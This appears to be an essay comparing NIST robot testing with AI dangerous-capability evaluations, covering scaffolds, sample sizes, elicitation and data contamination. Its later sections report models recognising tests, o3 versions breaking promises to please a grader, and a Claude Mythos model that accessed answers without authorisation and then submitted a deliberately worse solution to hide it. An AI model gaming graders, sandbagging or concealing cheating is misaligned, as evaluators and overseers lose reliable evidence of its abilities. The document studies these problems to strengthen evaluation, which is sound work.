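Robot tests are easier to copy, but the AI institutes have published more evidence on whether copies agree.

### Shared apparatus and configuration records

A shared apparatus would have prevented most of the disagreement between the three institutes that ran the same maths test. Evaluators already share much of the software they need. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) used AISI's free Inspect program to run five models on a public set of general-assistant tasks. But Starace had to patch Inspect so that Google's Gemini could combine its search tool with the others, and a data-formatting fault stopped many runs of Anthropic's models. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed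 Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points. The difference fell to 14 points when Starace counted the interrupted runs as failures.

In its robot tests, NIST fixes the terrain but lets the manufacturer choose the driver. AI evaluators could similarly fix the tasks, the software environment and the scoring, and leave the choice of scaffold open. A common scaffold makes models easier to compare, but it will suit some better than others. In Starace's experiment, a scaffold with a planner, a worker and a reviewer helped Anthropic's models on harder questions but did not help Gemini or GPT-5.5. Evaluators worried about danger should report both the score with the common scaffold and the best score with any scaffold they tried. Finding the best score takes more resources, mostly staff time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for just two models.

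Configuration records help a second team work out whether two scores differ because of the model or the set-up. They take little effort to keep, and the STREAM standard already covers most of them. But a record is only useful if the same version of the model remains available. Starace could not tie the preview version of Gemini to a fixed snapshot, so someone who repeats the experiment may be testing a different model under the same name.

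Records are most informative when evaluators change one setting at a time, as NIST does with lighting. The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker, a testbed for operators of power grids and other infrastructure, lets users vary the instructions, the tools or the environment separately and measure the effect of each.

### Retesting and adjustable difficulty

NIST requires a new set of tests whenever a robot's configuration changes. AI companies usually test each major new model, but an unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone writes a better scaffold or the price of tokens falls. Evaluators would therefore need to retest on a schedule as well as after each release.

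Repeating every test would be expensive. NIST's solution is to repeat a smaller selection, but this is riskier for AI than for robots. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. If a small selection contained many of these tasks, evaluators could miss an overall improvement. Evaluators could reduce this risk by choosing tasks that the old model nearly solved and adding a random sample of the rest.

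Adjustable difficulty would delay saturation. Irregular already sorts its hacking challenges into four levels, and Stormbreaker makes a scenario harder until the model fails. The main drawback is the time needed to build the harder levels, which took AISI five months for Zero Energy. Token budgets are easier to adjust, since evaluators can change them as quickly as a robot tester raises a hurdle. If they report scores at several budgets, readers can see whether a model was still improving when the test stopped.

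### Missing results, advance thresholds and user votes

When a robot developer skips a test or withholds the result, NIST prints "ABSTAINED" on the page for that test. AI companies have no agreed list of tests, so readers of a model report often can't tell what is missing. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies that tried several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and warn that similar selective reporting could spread to safety tests. A government institute could publish a short list of tests and ask companies to mark each one as completed, skipped or withheld. This would cost little, though a company could still run a test badly just to mark it as completed.

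When a robot's test result is missing, NIST advises buyers to assume that the robot cannot do the task. AI evaluators would have to reverse this advice. If a result is missing from a dangerous-capability evaluation, readers should assume that the model can do the task until the company shows otherwise. OpenAI already reasons this way when it counts a model's refusals on biology tests as successes.

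NIST also lets robot developers withhold a trial after seeing the result. AI evaluators should not copy this practice, because a buyer can avoid a robot with a missing score, but people whom a model might endanger cannot choose to avoid it.

Setting thresholds before testing stops a company from deciding what counts as dangerous after seeing the score. OpenAI already sets them in advance for some biology tests, and STREAM asks companies to report whether they registered their criteria before testing. Starace's study shows that registration is practical. Starace predicted in advance that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, then reported that the results contradicted this and listed every departure from the plan.

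Emergency responders and developers are equally represented on the committee that approves robot tests. For AI, the equivalent group would include people who defend hospital networks or respond to disease outbreaks. Some already act on test results. Constantin reports that after GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. But neither the centre nor hospitals have a vote on what OpenAI treats as Critical.

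Users with a vote could reject a test that measures something convenient but unimportant. They would also slow the process, and secrecy would limit who could take part. Their votes would matter less than firefighters' do, because a fire department can refuse to buy a robot, but a hospital cannot stop a company from releasing a model that attackers might use. To have influence, the committee would need a company or government to commit to using its tests.

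### Repetition and the reversed burden of proof

NIST's 80% reliability target suits a robot that has to succeed. Someone who wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous has to rule out a low success rate, which takes many more attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that n failures leave open at 95% confidence:

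p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table shows what that rate would mean for an attacker who can try ten times.

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate still possible | Attacker's chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 9.5% |

Ten failures, a typical number for AISI's early range tests, therefore provide almost no reassurance against a persistent attacker. AISI acknowledges that its earlier hacking tests had enough samples to show that bigger budgets help, but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

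At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. A stricter standard might require 95% confidence that an attacker who makes 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding even once. Meeting it would take 2,844 runs without a success, about 28 for each of the attacker's attempts, and would cost nearly $480,000 at the same price per run.

NIST saves time by letting a robot pass after 10 repetitions without a failure. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a similar tool for AI, optstop, which ends a test once the score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it skipped 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimates.

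Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail its first ten attempts 82% of the time, so a tester who stops after ten will probably miss the ability. Optstop therefore collects more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Evaluators have to be careful with simpler rules. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the Inspect manual, lists skipping further attempts after consistently wrong answers as a common use of early stopping. That rule is reasonable for comparing models but a poor way to show that a model is safe.

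Even 299 failures are evidence only about the elicitation that the evaluators tried. The success rate in the formula applies to one combination of model, prompt, scaffold, tools and budget, and it can differ for another. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A thousand failures at 10 million tokens would have been strong evidence of a low success rate at that budget, but Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs with 100 million.

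After 30 failures, an evaluator will therefore usually learn more from trying a different scaffold or a larger compute budget than from repeating the same run. If the score stays low as the budget grows, there is stronger evidence that the model can't do the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones well short of the goal, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. But the paper warns that a flat score under one set-up does not rule out gains under another.

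Proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability is hard, so a company can instead add safeguards whenever it cannot rule one out, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

### When a low score suits the developer

A robot manufacturer sends its best driver to a test, but an AI developer may gain from prompting its model poorly in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a low score can mean fewer safeguards and an earlier release. Without cheating, the developer can stop improving its prompts while the score is still safely below the threshold. Outsiders would struggle to tell this apart from a real lack of ability.

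The incentive differs from test to test. A company that sells security tools may want to show that its model is good at hacking, and OpenAI still released Astra after rating it Critical. A high score on a test of biological weapons knowledge has much less commercial value.

Readers can look for a double standard by comparing how a company runs the tests it advertises with how it runs its tests for dangerous capabilities. If its advertised coding score comes from a large token budget and the best of several attempts, it should run its biology and hacking tests the same way.

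An institute could also use testers who benefit from a high score, for example by paying outside specialists a bonus for each dangerous task they get a model to complete. The bonuses might cost little compared with training a model, but the specialists would need secure access to a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get much more limited access.

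### How much elicitation changes scores

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that weak elicitation can hide much of a model's capability. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which better elicitation nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of programming tasks. The table compares this result with Starace's own and those of researchers at AISI.

| Source | What changed | Effect on the result |
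|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet received stronger elicitation on programming tasks. | From 33% to 62.2% |
| AISI | The best models got 50 million tokens per hacking task instead of 2.5 million. | From tasks of about 2 hours to tasks of about 14 hours |
| *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* | Six models got 10 million tokens per advanced maths problem instead of 1 million. | Up 11.7 points on average |
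| *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* | The same models got 10 million tokens per medical question instead of 16,000. | Up 0.3 points on average |
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7 used its best scaffold instead of its worst on harder assistant tasks. | Up 28 points |
| Starace | GPT-5.5 did the same. | Up 6 points |

The hours in AISI's result are the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI said in May that the longest task in its suite took 12 hours. The maths result is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

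According to AISI, the gains are uneven because extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model can run an attack and see whether it worked, but it can't test a medical answer this way. Hacking tests are therefore likely to be especially sensitive to small computing budgets.

Feedback from the tester also affects scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could submit several answers to difficult academic questions. Their scores rose by 9.3 points over their first answers when they received no feedback, and by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right. This feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because real hackers usually know whether they have got in. It would be less realistic in a test of planning biological experiments, where a real result might take weeks.

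These effects may not shrink as models improve. In Starace's experiment, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from better scaffolds on harder questions, though the simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. AISI found that newer models benefit more from large token budgets. Over the past year, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete grew about 60% faster when AISI tested them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A regulator who relied on the smaller budget would underestimate both current ability and the rate of progress.

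### Test answers in the training data

Unlike a robot on a plywood stepfield, an AI model may pass a test by repeating memorised answers. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, a 2025 index of company transparency found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Overlap between the test and the training data makes a model look better on an ordinary benchmark and more dangerous on a dangerous-capability evaluation. The second error is less safe than it first seems, because it gives the company a reason to dismiss a high score, and outsiders cannot check whether overlap explains the score without information about the training data.

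A developer could also use a published test to lower a model's score, by training the model to refuse or fail those particular questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. No public report of a developer doing this to a dangerous-capability evaluation has turned up, but the possibility makes a low score on published questions weaker evidence of safety.

### Models that recognise a test or please a grader

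An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is taking a test, whereas a stepfield does not affect whether a robot tries. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Training can also teach a model to pursue whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse.

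The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

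These were unfinished versions that OpenAI had not trained for safety, so the percentages do not apply to released models. The experiment still shows why good behaviour on a test may be misleading. An honest model and one that only seeks the grader's approval can get the same score when the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues also found that models can game tests of reward-seeking. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user.

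A model's desire to please the grader could help or hurt dangerous-capability evaluations. A model will try hard if it thinks the grader rewards success, which improves elicitation, but may hold back if it thinks a low score is better. Højmark and colleagues cite a case where one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was hiding its cheating, not a dangerous ability, but the case shows that a model can lower its own score on purpose.

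Evaluators could adapt the experiment to look for hidden abilities. They could teach one copy of a model that the grader rewards success at hacking and another that it rewards failure, then give both the same tasks. If the first copy did much better, the second copy's score would understate the model's ability. Evaluators would need permission to retrain the model, so for most leading models only the developer could run this check or allow it.

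Physical products can also behave differently when they are being tested. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Open and secret tests

Publishing an AI test helps outsiders find its faults, as it does with a robot test. But it also makes scores harder to trust, because developers can train a model on the questions to raise or lower its score.

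Secrecy protects the questions, but it also means that outsiders cannot repeat the test and that mistakes such as AISI's misconfigured router may go unnoticed. A model may also still recognise a test it has never seen, for example because a simulated company has no real customers or the task looks like an exercise.

Mixing published and secret tasks would work better than using either alone. Evaluators could publish the type of task, the scoring rules and a set of practice tasks, and keep a second set of similar difficulty secret for scoring. A much higher score on the published tasks than on the secret ones would suggest that the model had memorised answers, while a much lower score would suggest that someone had trained it to fail the published tasks. Evaluators would have to keep writing new tasks, since secret ones can leak.

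### Objections to the analogy

A response robot has a limited set of uses, and 20 to 30 tests can cover most of them. A general AI model can attempt almost anything that involves text or computers, so it has too many abilities to cover this way. Evaluators can reply that they only need to test the abilities required for specific threats, much as a bomb squad chooses robot tests for buses and trains.

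This reply is convincing when a model succeeds, because a single serious ability may be enough to justify safeguards, but it is weaker when a model fails. A robot that cannot open a door cannot search the room behind it, whereas if a model cannot complete one step of an attack, a person or another model may be able to do it. Evaluators therefore also need to test people working with the model, which takes longer than an automated test.

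**AI changes too quickly for specific tasks to become formal standards.** NIST's stepfields took about six years to go from competition to formal standard. AISI's Zero Energy was already too easy for the best models the first time AISI tested them on it. If a committee spent years approving a particular hacking task, every leading model could probably solve it by the time it was approved.

Outdated test data is a problem for robots too, though a milder one than for AI. NIST's guide describes robot data as "short-lived" because the machines keep changing, so it favours many quick tests over a few detailed ones. AI evaluators could replace their tasks often but standardise the parts that last longer, such as configuration records, rules for missing results and how they calculate confidence.

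AI evaluators who adopted common test procedures would still have to publish quickly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a review of 11,628 records on language models in medicine, which found a growing delay between the release of the newest model in a study and the study's publication. Common procedures could shorten the preparation, but they would not speed up journal publication.

**Publishing the test may be dangerous.** NIST can let anyone build a copy of its stepfield because the plans are harmless. That approach can't be used for a detailed biology test, which could show someone which steps in making a weapon are difficult and how to get past them.

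A confidential test can still be shared among trusted sites. NIST's full set of robot tests is available at just over ten facilities, and a similar number of governments and blocs belong to the international AI measurement network. If several of their institutes ran the same confidential test, they could check each other's results without publishing the test. Each institute would need secure computers and vetted staff, and every extra site would increase the risk of a leak. The public would also have to trust the institutes' account of the results, since it could not reproduce the test.
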